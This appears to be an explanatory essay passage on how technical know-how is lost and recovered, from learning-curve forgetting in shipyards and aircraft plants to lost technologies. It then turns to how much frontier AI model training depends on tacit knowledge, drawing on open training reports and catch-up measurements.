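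According to Ritchie, disarmament would therefore need its own institutions. The end of nuclear testing, for example, depends on a treaty, an organisation to administer it and a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which make a return to testing more difficult. A country could go further and give up nuclear power too, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty protects the right to civilian nuclear energy. Ritchie admits that much of this is speculation, since no established nuclear power has disarmed, though South Africa "comes close".

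Ritchie expects remnants of a dismantled system to survive for a long time, while the chance to pass on its tacit knowledge shrinks. An engineer who was 30 when South Africa ended its programme in 1989 is about 67 now. The country could still find some of its former bomb-makers to question, but probably not for much longer.

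## How fast industries forget, and which lost skills were recovered

Nobody has measured how quickly weapons laboratories lose their skills. Economists have tried to measure the loss of skills in shipyards and aircraft factories, where managers record the hours of work each ship or aircraft takes. If workers need more hours for the same job after output falls, they may have lost some of what they had learned.

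### Learning curves with forgetting

Aircraft manufacturers noticed early that the labour needed for each plane falls by a roughly fixed percentage every time the total number built doubles. Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, describes the standard 80% curve, on which the eighth plane takes 80% as much labour as the fourth, and the hundredth 80% as much as the fiftieth. As a formula, the cost of a unit is

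**C = a·K^(−b)**

K is the producer's experience, counted in units built, and a is the cost when K equals 1. The exponent b sets how steeply the cost falls. On an 80% curve, doubling K multiplies the cost by 0.8, so b is about 0.322.

In 1936, the engineer Theodore Wright reported that the unit cost of aircraft fell as cumulative production rose. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, points out that Wright was careful not to call this a learning curve and offered three explanations for it. This matters because costs can also fall when a factory buys better machines, and those savings are not lost when workers forget their skills.

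In the original formula, K is everything the producer has ever made, so it can never fall. In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple published *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, which let experience fade:

**K(t) = r·K(t−1) + q(t)**

Here q(t) is the output in period t, and r is the retention rate, the share of accumulated experience still effective one period later. If r is 1, no experience is lost and the formula reduces to the ordinary learning curve. If r is less than 1, a unit produced last month counts for more than one produced last year.

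If a producer makes q units each period and retains a fraction r of its experience from one period to the next, its experience stops growing at q/(1−r), because it then forgets as much each period as it learns. A factory that makes 20 aircraft a year and retains 96% of its experience each month will never have the effective experience of more than about 42 aircraft. If it cuts its output to a tenth, its experience eventually falls to a tenth as well, and on an 80% learning curve each aircraft then costs about twice as much. A government that keeps a small production line open to preserve a skill will therefore preserve only part of it.

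### The Liberty ships

Argote, Beckman and Epple tested the formula on Liberty ships, the standard cargo vessels that American yards built during the Second World War. Each yard's first ships took more than six months to build, but by late 1943 a ship took thirty days, according to course material from the University of Houston. Output per worker rose by about 40% a year over three years. The yards are unusually useful for comparison because they built some 2,700 ships to nearly the same design but started at different times and worked at different speeds.

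The three researchers used monthly figures to estimate how a yard's output depended on its labour, equipment and experience, and how much of that experience it kept from one month to the next. A typical estimate was about 75%. At that rate, a yard that stopped for a year would keep only 3% of its experience. Yards that opened later were more productive from the start, so some of what the early yards had learned reached them. Once a yard was in production, it apparently gained nothing further from the others.

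Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to the original records in the National Archives and found much less forgetting than earlier studies had, possibly none. The blog post *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* quotes the physicist César Hidalgo, who puts the earlier estimates at a loss of 15% to 25% a month and Thompson's at 3% to 6%. The earlier rates are hard to believe, because shipbuilders would forget nearly everything in a year. Hidalgo adds that at Thompson's rates a yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year, but this is true only at 6% a month. At 3%, it would still have 69%.

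With the archive records, Thompson could control for changes in what each yard was building. A yard that switches from standard ships to an unfamiliar type needs more labour per ship. If the switch comes as output of standard ships is falling, a model that treats all ships as alike will probably wrongly attribute the extra labour to forgetting. Thompson had already found in 2001 that heavy investment in equipment and a decline in the ships' quality explained much of the rise in productivity that economists had credited to learning.

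### The Lockheed L-1011

Lockheed built the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-bodied airliner, from 1970 to 1984. The plane competed with the very similar DC-10 in a volatile market, and Lockheed's output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* uses the labour hours for 238 of the 250 planes. The uneven output makes these data valuable, because forgetting is very hard to detect when production is steady. The same smooth fall in costs could then come from moderate learning with no forgetting, or from faster learning with some forgetting.

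The first 112 planes followed an ordinary learning curve. The 112th took 226,000 labor hours to build, about a sixth as many as the first. The hours per plane then rose through a slump in orders and kept rising after output recovered, reaching a second peak with plane 181 in March 1980.

Benkard estimated that 96% of experience was retained each month, which leaves 61% after a year. Allowing for forgetting reduced the model's squared errors by more than three-quarters. Benkard also had to allow for a new version of the plane with a shorter fuselage, since only about 70% of the experience gained on one version carried over to the other. The first plane of the new version needed about 25% more labour than one more plane of the old version would have. When Benkard left out the change of version, the estimated monthly retention rate fell to 95.2%, a small example of the error that Thompson found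 in the Liberty ship estimates.

Lockheed's contract with its union may have made the forgetting worse. When the company cut jobs, senior workers could take junior workers' jobs, and those workers could then displace others. When it hired, it had to promote and retrain existing staff first. One change could move as many as ten people into unfamiliar work, so the company could lose skill even when most of its employees stayed.

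Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski disputed Benkard's explanation. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analysed costs at McDonnell Douglas, the maker of the DC-10, and knew what happened on an assembly line when orders changed. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) reports that the three economists added strikes, parts shortages and the number of grounded aircraft to the model. When aircraft are grounded, airlines may demand spare parts, which the manufacturer then takes from unfinished planes. These factors explained the costs of another airliner, the MD-80, very well without any forgetting, and they reduced the apparent role of forgetting in the L-1011 programme.

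But the economists had no figures for Lockheed's parts shortages, so they used a substitute measure. Benkard had also found that a strike in late 1977 did not explain the rise in hours. Parts are likely to run short when a company is expanding quickly, which is also when it has the most people to retrain, so the two explanations are hard to separate in Lockheed's data. Kleiner and colleagues also found that costs rose only slightly around strikes and soon returned to normal. This is weak evidence about a long halt, because managers worked on the production line during the strikes and kept in practice.

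Organisations can lose experience because people leave or because those who stay get out of practice. Production figures for a whole company cannot separate the two causes. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) separates them using records of individual paramedics on emergency ambulance runs in Mississippi from 1991 to 2005. It found that staff turnover caused about twice as much forgetting as the decay of individual skills. That decay also depends on the task. *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, a laboratory study that had people repeat a task up to 114 days after learning it, suggests that people may forget almost nothing about riding a bicycle but a lot about a procedure such as operating a computer.

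### What a ten-year halt would cost

If production stops, q is zero and experience shrinks by the factor r every year. After T years, the cost of the next unit has risen by a factor of

**r^(−bT)**

If a producer halts for ten years and r is 0.6 a year, close to Benkard's estimate, it keeps 0.6% of its experience. On an 80% learning curve, its cost is then about 5.2 times as high as before the halt. If r is 0.95, it keeps 60% and its cost is only about 1.2 times as high. Whether a ten-year halt is a serious obstacle or a minor expense therefore depends on whether Benkard or the critics are right.

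The result also depends on the learning curve. Benkard's model with forgetting has a much steeper curve than the standard one, with b at 0.63. With that exponent and Benkard's retention rate, the cost after ten years would be about 22 times as high. An estimate of r belongs with the b estimated from the same data, because combining figures from different studies can easily produce a result that neither study supports.

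The formula gives absurd answers over two generations. After fifty years, a retention rate of 0.95 implies that costs slightly more than double, while a rate of 0.6 implies that they rise about 3,700-fold. At the lower rate, a returning producer would have far higher costs than the people who made the first unit with no experience. Even after ten years at that rate, a company that had the effective experience of 100 aircraft would have that of only 0.6 of an aircraft, and the formula would put its costs above a beginner's. A sensible model would cap costs at the beginner's level, or probably lower, because later builders have documents, old products and the knowledge that the product can be built.

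The estimates also come from producers that never stopped for long. The formula assumes that a producer loses the same proportion of its knowledge every year, but in a long hiatus many workers might retire within a few years of one another, while a good archive might lose almost nothing. Learning curves also measure how many hours a job takes, rather than whether anyone can do it. Lockheed's workers became slower but could always build the plane, whereas the makers of Fogbank had to find out why their product did not form at all. No learning curve would have predicted how long that took.

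### Skills that need many practitioners

A skill can also decline while people still practise it, if too few do. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed this explanation for the loss of skills in Tasmania in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). Rising seas cut Tasmania off from the Australian mainland more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, its Aboriginal population of perhaps 4,000 had a much simpler set of tools than people on the mainland. Earlier Tasmanians had made bone tools and eaten fish, but both disappeared from the archaeological record between about 4,000 and 3,000 years ago.

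In Henrich's model, all N learners in each generation try to copy the most skilled person in the generation before. Most end up less skilled than that person, because copying a difficult skill is error-prone. A few do better, through luck or a useful mistake, and the next generation copies the best learner. A larger group is more likely to include at least one learner who matches or surpasses the person they copied.

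Henrich describes the results of copying with a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side. The most common result falls short of the master's skill by an amount α, and β measures how widely the results vary. From one generation to the next, the expected change in the best person's skill is

**−α + β(ln N + 0.577)**

The first term is the usual loss in copying, and the second is the gain from having many learners to choose from. The skill holds steady when the two are equal, which gives the critical number of practitioners:

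**N\* = e^(α/β − 0.577)**

A skill needs about 616 learners to survive at its present level if α is seven times β, but only 31 if α is four times β. With fewer learners, the skill declines until it is easy enough for the group to sustain. Anything that makes copying more accurate, such as a manual or a training course, lowers α and can greatly reduce the number of learners needed. The model also implies that a group may keep its simple skills and lose its difficult ones, as Henrich thinks the Tasmanians did.

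Archaeologists disagree about whether this happened in Tasmania. The model shows that a small, isolated population could lose a skill, but the Tasmanians may have given up fishing and bone tools because they no longer found them worth the trouble. Some archaeologists suggest that they turned to richer food, such as seals. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that the risks and demands of an environment explain the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools better than population size does. He also objected to the assumption that every learner can identify and copy the best practitioner. Krist Vaesen and colleagues extended the criticism to all models of this kind in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). Henrich and others replied that the critics had misunderstood the models' assumptions.

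The strongest support from outside Tasmania comes from a 2010 study by Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd, which compared the traditional fishing tools of ten island societies in Oceania. Larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. But ten is a small sample, and studies of hunter-gatherers elsewhere have often found no such relationship.

Laboratory experiments can at least test the mechanism. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people play a computer game in which they made a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net after watching a demonstration. Larger groups were better at keeping the net-making skill. In 2014, Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues, including Henrich, passed skills along chains of ten "generations". When learners could study the work of five predecessors instead of one, their image editing improved over the generations.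 Their skill at tying climbing knots declined either way, but less with five predecessors.

Other experiments have found no advantage in larger groups. In 2019, Nicolas Fay and colleagues reported that people improving on one another's paper aeroplanes made less progress when they could learn from more predecessors, perhaps because they had too much information to absorb. Group size therefore seems to help with some tasks and not others. These experiments all lasted hours and used skills that a beginner can attempt immediately, whereas weapons designers train for years.

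Nobody has measured α or β for any modern profession, so we cannot use the formula to calculate how many weapons designers a country needs. It does suggest that a skill held by fifty people, like American weapons design in the late 1980s, is more fragile than one held by thousands. Unlike Henrich's islanders, a modern laboratory has written records, can recruit promising students from abroad, and can compare a design with the results of old tests.

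### An engine, a building material and a weapon

Three technologies often appear in popular lists of lost knowledge. They differ in which parts of the know-how survived and in how later recovery attempts turned out.

| Technology | What survived | What was missing | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-1 rocket engine | Drawings, complete engines, some retired staff | Unrecorded adjustments and the suppliers | Engineers took engines apart and test-fired a major component |
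| Roman concrete | Buildings, raw materials, a Roman architect's instructions | Some details of how builders mixed it | Other cements replaced it, and researchers recovered much of the method |
| Greek fire | Descriptions of its effects and a few hints about ingredients | The recipe, the equipment and any sample | Modern weapons do more, but nobody can confirm a reconstruction |

#### The F-1 engine

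Five F-1 engines powered the first stage of the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. The Saturn V last flew in 1973. NASA kept the blueprints on microfilm, contrary to a popular story that it lost them. It also kept many other documents and several engines.

The drawings of the F-1 rocket engine did not fully describe the engines that were built, because skilled welders and machinists made each one largely by hand and often did not record their small adjustments. Lee Hutchinson's 2013 Ars Technica article *How NASA brought the monstrous F-1 "moon rocket" engine back to life* describes how a team of young engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center studied the engines. The team took one apart, scanned the pieces to make computer models, and refurbished the gas generator, which drives the engine's fuel pumps. They fired the generator successfully in January 2013.

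A small team restored an original F-1 part in a modest amount of time, but restoring a part is easier than making a new one. Nobody has since built a complete F-1. Two companies proposed an updated version, which NASA did not order. It had far fewer parts because modern factories could cast or machine larger pieces, so there was no point in copying thousands of hand-made welds.

The surviving engines also preserved the solution to the original programme's hardest problem, unstable combustion, which tended to destroy early F-1s. Engineers ran about 2,000 full-scale tests to fix it, sometimes setting off small bombs inside a running engine to see whether the flame would steady again. The solution was a pattern of metal baffles on the plate that sprays fuel into the engine. Later engineers can measure those baffles without repeating the tests, though they would need new tests if they changed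 the design much.

#### Roman concrete

Roman builders mixed lime with volcanic ash and lumps of rock to make a concrete that could set under water. Some of their harbours and the dome of the Pantheon have lasted for nearly two thousand years. Large-scale building in concrete declined with the western empire, which had provided the money, organised labour and transport, though builders in some places kept using mortar made with volcanic ash.

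The Roman architect Vitruvius wrote down instructions for making concrete, including the proportions of lime and ash, and copies of his book survived the Middle Ages, but the instructions alone did not bring Roman concrete back into general use. In the 1750s, the engineer John Smeaton tested different limes and Italian volcanic ash to find a mortar for the Eddystone lighthouse off the English coast. His work contributed to the development of modern cements, which worked well enough that most builders had little reason to recover the exact Roman method.

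Researchers took a new interest in Roman concrete because it lasts so long. In *Hot mixing* (2023), Linda Seymour and colleagues examined small white lumps of lime that earlier researchers had often blamed on careless mixing. They concluded that the Romans had added quicklime, a highly reactive form of lime that gives off heat when mixed with water. Vitruvius instead describes combining the lime with water beforehand. When the team cracked samples of concrete made with quicklime and ran water through them, the lumps dissolved and filled the cracks within two weeks, while samples without quicklime did not heal. An unfinished building site in Pompeii later provided direct evidence of the method, including heaps of dry quicklime already mixed with ash.

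Researchers therefore needed the physical remains to correct the written record. The correction took so long mainly because few people were looking. The research does not show that modern concrete is generally worse. Most modern structures contain steel, which eventually rusts but carries loads that Roman concrete could not. We also see only the Roman buildings that lasted.

#### Greek fire

Greek fire was a burning liquid that Byzantine sailors sprayed at enemy ships. According to the chronicler Theophanes, a refugee named Kallinikos brought it to Constantinople in the seventh century, and it helped the city survive Arab attacks. The emperors kept it a state secret. In the tenth century, Constantine VII told his son to refuse any foreign request for it and to say that an angel had revealed it to the first Christian emperor.

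Alex Roland argued in *Secrecy, Technology, and War* (1992) that the Byzantines protected the secret of Greek fire by dividing it up, so that few people knew the whole system. That system included the fuel, a way to heat and pressurise it, the nozzle, and the skill of using all this on a wooden ship. In the early ninth century the Bulgars captured 36 nozzles and a supply of the liquid, but there is no record that they used them. By 1204, when crusaders took Constantinople from the sea, the defenders apparently no longer had the weapon. Historians do not know whether the Byzantines had lost the recipe, the trained crews or their supply of crude oil, which probably came from around the Black Sea.

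People can again do what Greek fire did, although *Can Knowledge be preserved in the long run?* (Panigrahy, 2018) calls it a classic example of a lost technology. The historian John Haldon and colleagues built a bronze pump, filled it with heated crude oil and pine resin, and used it to burn a boat. Modern flamethrowers are even more powerful. As with flint knapping, we cannot tell whether the reconstruction matches the original, because no sample of Greek fire survives.

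### When a loss lasts

Taken together, the measurements and the histories suggest that a loss of know-how is most likely to last under the following conditions:

- Few people practise the skill. A handful of retirements can then end it.
- The people who know it keep it secret. Secrecy limits the number of copies and students, and a divided secret like Greek fire can fail when any one part goes missing.
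- Nobody wants the product. Panigrahy notes that markets abandon even useful technologies when they stop paying, and the know-how then begins to fade.
- Trials are expensive, slow or dangerous. A flint knapper can ruin a hundred stones in an afternoon and learn from each, but an engineer cannot treat rocket engines that way.
- No substitute gives the same result. Otherwise people can regain the capability without recovering the old technique.

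Demand probably matters most, because it affects all the other factors. A government or company that badly wants the product can hire more people, pay for trials and look for substitutes. Roman concrete remained only partly understood for centuries, although its ingredients were cheap and its instructions had survived, while the United States relearned how to make Fogbank in about two years because it needed the warheads. The two also differed in difficulty, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

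Lack of demand is also the hardest condition to guarantee for a dangerous technology. The Roman emperors who ordered harbours are gone, but a disarmed government may want its weapons back in a crisis. A ban can keep practitioners few and trials difficult for as long as governments enforce it, but people may still want the technology.

A substitute can help keep an old skill lost while preserving the capability that the skill provided. Cheap modern cement removed the reason to recover the Roman method, which helped keep it lost, just as transistors would allow engineers to forget how to make vacuum tubes. But builders could still put up a harbour. Uninventing a weapon means removing the capability, so forgetting one design achieves nothing if people have a better one. For example, SpaceX's Starship is more powerful than the Saturn V, and its builders did not need to make any of the older rocket's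 F-1 engines.

Practitioners can deliberately prevent these losses. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* mentions the Ise shrine in Japan, which has stood for many centuries. Carpenters rebuild its wooden buildings every 20 years, partly as a religious act of renewal and partly so that each generation can teach the next while its own experience is still fresh.

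## How much of frontier AI training depends on unwritten know-how

The argument for uninvention rests on the premise that building the technology takes tacit knowledge. In AI, the relevant technology is frontier training, which means training the most capable general models of the day with the largest amounts of computation. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do this work and publish little about their methods. A few other groups train smaller models and publish nearly everything about the process, including their mistakes. Their records are the best evidence of which parts of the work people can write down.

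A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to predict text. In pretraining, the first and usually longest phase, a computer runs the model over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). The computer repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards successful attempts.

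### Secret and tacit knowledge in AI companies

Much of what an AI company hides from its competitors is explicit knowledge. The training program is code, the data recipe is a list of sources and proportions, and the settings are numbers in a file. All of these can outlast the people who wrote them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and none came with its full data recipe. The recipes must still exist in some written form, because a computer had to follow them.

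Welders on the F-1 rocket engine could make small adjustments without recording them, but nobody can change an AI training run without changing an instruction or a file. A company that saves everything therefore has a nearly complete description of what its computers did. But that description does not explain why the staff chose those settings, which alternatives had already failed, or what they would have done if the run had gone wrong. Most of the tacit knowledge in AI training, if there is much of it, must be in the staff's judgement about such things.

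Legal disputes between AI companies are often about knowledge that has been written down. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files before leaving for OpenAI. A company can archive the same files that a departing engineer could copy.

The table separates what is public, what is secret but written down, and what depends on judgement at each stage of a training run.

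| Stage | Published | Secret but written down | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data selection | Whole datasets and filtering programs from open projects | Companies' sources and proportions | Noticing that something is wrong with the data |
| Architecture and settings | Designs of open-weight models | Unpublished changes and failed experiments | Knowing which published technique a run needs |
| Running the cluster | Training software | Internal tools and fault records | Finding the cause of a failure quickly |
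| Recovery from instability | Known remedies and some logbooks | Logs of the largest runs | Deciding whether to wait, adjust or restart |
| Reinforcement learning | Algorithms and some sets of tasks | Most tasks and scoring programs | Choosing tasks and settings that theory does not determine |
| Evaluation | Public tests | Private tests | Deciding which small differences to trust |

### Choosing the data and the design

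Two open projects document these stages in unusual detail. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models of up to 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. The institute released the data, code, training logs and intermediate copies of the model. Marin, a Stanford project, published a frank retrospective on its own 32-billion-parameter model.

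The Olmo team trained on a mixture of about 6 trillion tokens from web pages, academic papers and computer code. The team published the mixture, the larger pool it came from, and the programs that removed duplicates, so anyone with enough storage can copy all of this.

Marin's retrospective describes a kind of problem that a data recipe does not prepare people for. Questions from GSM8k, a standard test of school mathematics, had slipped into the training data. The team had already changed its software to exclude them, but an old copy of the data remained on the cluster. The model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model, because it had learned the questions in one format and the test used another. Having seen the questions would be expected to raise a model's score, so the team had to recognise that a suspiciously low score could also mean they were in the training data.

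In another case, the training loss suddenly shifted while the loss on separate test data stayed steady. The Marin team concluded that the data had changed, not the model, and traced the problem to a shuffling method that used little compute but had put similar documents together. Working this out took experience, but anyone can now read the explanation and use the better shuffling method the team adopted.

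Much of a model's design is also easy to copy. Marin took the dimensions of its 32-billion-parameter model from OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. Choosing between designs is harder. *How Open Frontier Labs Actually Train Their Models* (Bakouch, 2026), the announcement of a talk by a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, promises examples of decisions that looked obvious in retrospect and others that "still don't have clean answers".

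### Keeping a large run going

In 2022 Meta published the first detailed public record of a very large training run when it released OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters. Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* describes the record as the full logbook of the day-to-day training process. A post on a programming forum, *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*, describes it as 114 pages covering months of round-the-clock work by nine people. The run lasted from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022. According to the web page *OPT-175B*, the amount of computation the model needed implies that the cluster was doing useful work for only 52% to 59% of that time.

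Later open training runs needed less intervention. Olmo 3 took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of its main model, on up to 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Pretraining took about 47 of those days, including every restart after a crash. Marin began on machines that other users could take away at any moment, and Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that recovery from these interruptions was nearly automatic. The team even moved to an older type of chip mid-run after a slight change to the software. Google makes those chips and has an interest in presenting them as reliable, but Marin's own account also treats the move as routine.

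Software apparently now does much of the skilled work that Meta's nine people did by hand. This may not be true of the largest clusters. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, frontier companies will soon have data centres with millions of processors. The companies do not publish logbooks from training runs on that scale, so outsiders cannot tell how much the companies' staff still rely on unwritten know-how.

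Even small training runs can fail in ways that are hard to see. Hugging Face's *Smol Training Playbook*, a long public guide from October 2025, describes how the company restarted the training of a three-billion-parameter model after a trillion tokens. The model was learning, but less well than it should have, because a bug gave several processors the same random numbers.

### When training becomes unstable

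Engineers call a sudden jump in the loss during training a loss spike. Marin's 32-billion-parameter model had many more spikes than the project's earlier, smaller model. Because the team worked in public, it got plenty of advice. Some people said the run was doomed, while others thought the spikes looked acceptable. Marin's staff also found them acceptable at first, since the model recovered quickly each time.

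The team then limited how far any one batch of data could change the parameters, and had the program skip suspicious updates. The spikes became milder but did not stop, and after 80,000 steps they were out of control. The team then rebuilt the program's record of recent updates, which it called "necromancy", and this helped for a few thousand steps. It also tried Muon, a newer algorithm for adjusting the parameters, without lasting success. Finally, it added QK-Norm, a small design change that keeps some of the model's internal values within bounds. The spikes disappeared, and the model recovered within about 10 billion tokens, out of more than 6 trillion in the full run.

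Researchers at the Allen Institute and Google DeepMind had already reported that the remedy, QK-Norm, protects large models against spikes. Marin's team had considered it but left it out, partly from what it called "some hubris", because the smaller model and a trial run with 70 billion parameters had both been stable without it. Meta also seemed to have trained much larger models without it. The team therefore had the explicit knowledge but lacked the judgement to see that this run needed QK-Norm.

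The laser builders Collins studied had a similar problem, since they could not make a laser work even with the written sources. But the Marin team recovered without visiting a more experienced laboratory. It had saved a copy of the model at step 80,000 and could try one remedy after another from that point, whereas a weapons designer cannot go back to the moment before an explosion and change one component.

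Later builders can adopt such remedies from the start. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (February 2026) described a model with 400 billion parameters that its makers trained on 17 trillion tokens without a loss spike. They used Muon, which had failed to rescue Marin's run, in a design that included several measures to keep values within bounds. This fits the view that people are codifying the skill quickly, though one smooth run does not prove that the problem is solved.

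### Reinforcement learning and evaluation

Reinforcement learning has less theory behind it than pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues say they had to run several experiments to find good settings for each new base model. In an earlier stage of post-training, they tested four learning rates (how strongly each batch changes the parameters) in parallel, running each on 256 processors for 36 hours. A systematic search like this can replace experience, but it takes more computing time.

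Companies keep secret most of what they know about which tasks to use in post-training and how to reward them, but their staff get more practice at post-training than at pretraining. Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* notes that laboratories can improve post-training almost continuously, while changes to pretraining have to wait for one of a few large runs a year. People therefore have fewer chances to learn pretraining at full scale, much as weapons designers had few chances to test their designs.

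Developers need evaluation at every stage, because they compare data and designs on small models before committing to a large one. Small models often do no better than chance on difficult tests, and random variation can hide a real improvement. The Olmo team collected 23,000 scores from 70 other models and used them to group tests that rank models similarly. It also looked for substitute measures that detect improvement even in small models, and dropped the noisiest tests. The researchers still set one threshold and moved a few tests between groups by hand. They published the resulting set of tests, so successors can use it without having the judgement that went into it.

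### Pay, hiring and companies that fell behind

AI companies pay a lot for experienced people. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, around twice as much as at the Chinese company DeepSeek, even after adjusting for prices. But high pay is weak evidence of tacit knowledge, since a company may be paying for talent or for what a recruit remembers of a rival's secrets. Constant hiring can also damage know-how that recruits can't bring with them. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) points out that research programmes depend on trust, institutional knowledge and teams that work together over time.

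Companies that lagged despite having plenty of chips are better evidence. Epoch AI estimated that Google had about 25% of the available computing power, Meta and OpenAI 11% each, and Anthropic 6%, according to the podcast site PodRocket in 2026. Model quality did not follow that order. In December 2026, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first among publicly available models.

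Meta had as much computing power as OpenAI but fell behind in 2025, and then hired researchers from its rivals at enormous expense. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which scored about as well on Epoch AI's index of general capability as the leading models had two months earlier. Meta seems to have lacked know-how and bought it by hiring people. But it also reorganised its research and continued to invest in data centres, so the hiring may not explain all of the improvement.

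xAI is a similar case. Epoch AI's speculative estimates suggest that it used more than seven times as much computation to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, as OpenAI used for GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored higher. Yet xAI had only existed since 2023. With plenty of chips and staff who had learned the work elsewhere, a new company came close to the frontier in about two years.

Amazon, one of the world's largest owners of data centres, released the open-weight model Ergo on 1 December 2026. By Raschka's measure it was 175 days behind, though Amazon may have wanted a cheap model rather than the best possible one. Experienced companies struggle too. After Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, The Information attributed the model's quality to better pretraining, which OpenAI had recently had difficulties with.

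### How quickly competitors catch up

Leading companies' know-how has rarely kept them ahead for long. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of the "reasoning" models, which use reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI published few details of the method, but DeepSeek released the comparable R1 in January 2025, 130 days later by Raschka's count, and several other laboratories had similar models within months of o1. Epoch AI roughly estimates that R1 took a tenth of the computation o1 did.

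A small academic team also came close to reproducing DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* reports that open-weight models did not match OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, more than a year after its release. They took only about seven months to match GPT-4o, from May to December 2024.

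Researchers have since measured the lag in several ways. The figures in the table are from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Mozilla and Raschka. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* explains the comparison of hacking skills.

| Date of finding | What was compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
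| October 2025 | General capability (Epoch AI) | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General capability (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro across several fields (CAISI) | About 8 months |
| September 2026 | Length of tasks that models can complete (Mozilla) | About 4.4 months |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model (Raschka) | 93 days |

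*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open models lagged closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or not, so the larger figure is probably more accurate. The companies that make closed models may also have had better models they had not released.

Even an eight-month lag is short compared with the years Pakistan reportedly needed to master a proven bomb design. A large training run alone can take about three months, so a laboratory that matches a new model after four months must already have had nearly all the necessary skills when the model came out.

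Some of the catching up, however, doesn't require understanding how the leader trained its model. A competitor can collect a model's answers and train its own model on them, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with its Claude models. Epoch AI thinks distillation may cut the computation needed to match a model several-fold. Models built with Marin's and the Allen Institute's open recipes also lag behind the best open-weight models, so fully public knowledge supports somewhat less catching up than the figures in the table suggest.

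Comparisons between companies also cannot measure the tacit skills that every company has, because no company falls behind for lack of them. A long hiatus would remove these shared skills too. The short delays show that no single company has much unwritten knowledge that its rivals cannot quickly replace, but not how long people would need to relearn the work if nobody had trained a large model for decades. Collins's study of the laser had the same limitation.

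### Know-how or computing power

A laboratory may also lag because it has too few chips. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Chinese companies have skilled researchers, but American export controls have left them with far fewer chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

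Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two causes. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. In simplified form, their equation is

**ln(y/(1−y)) = a + b·log C + period + company + model**

Here y is the model's score and C is the computation used to train it. The period term captures progress that all developers share, the company term captures how much better one developer does than others with the same computation, and the last term is whatever remains. The researchers estimate that ten times as much computation adds 0.79 to the left-hand side, which would raise a score of 50% to about 69%.

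Computation explains an estimated 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models. The computation behind the top model grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 between the first and last parts of the period studied, while progress shared across companies had the effect of only a 7.5-fold increase in computation. Differences between companies mattered more for small models, where some developers used computation up to 61 times as efficiently as others.

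The company term is an imperfect measure of know-how. It is highest for Microsoft, at about 60 times the efficiency of small developers, but only 2.3 times for DeepSeek, which is known for its efficiency. Microsoft trained its small models partly on text written by larger models, which is an advantage in data rather than skill. Mertens and colleagues also found that one company's models could differ in efficiency by a factor of about 40, so a developer's skill does not reliably carry over from one model to the next.

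Some of the gains the equation attributes to computation may also have depended on skill. A company has to know how to keep a huge cluster running before it can use 5,000 times as much computation, and a company without that skill never produces a large model for the dataset. The data also end in March 2025, when laboratories were only beginning to rely on reinforcement learning for reasoning. The results make it unlikely that the leaders owe their position mainly to secret methods, but they are less informative about how much unwritten skill large-scale training requires.

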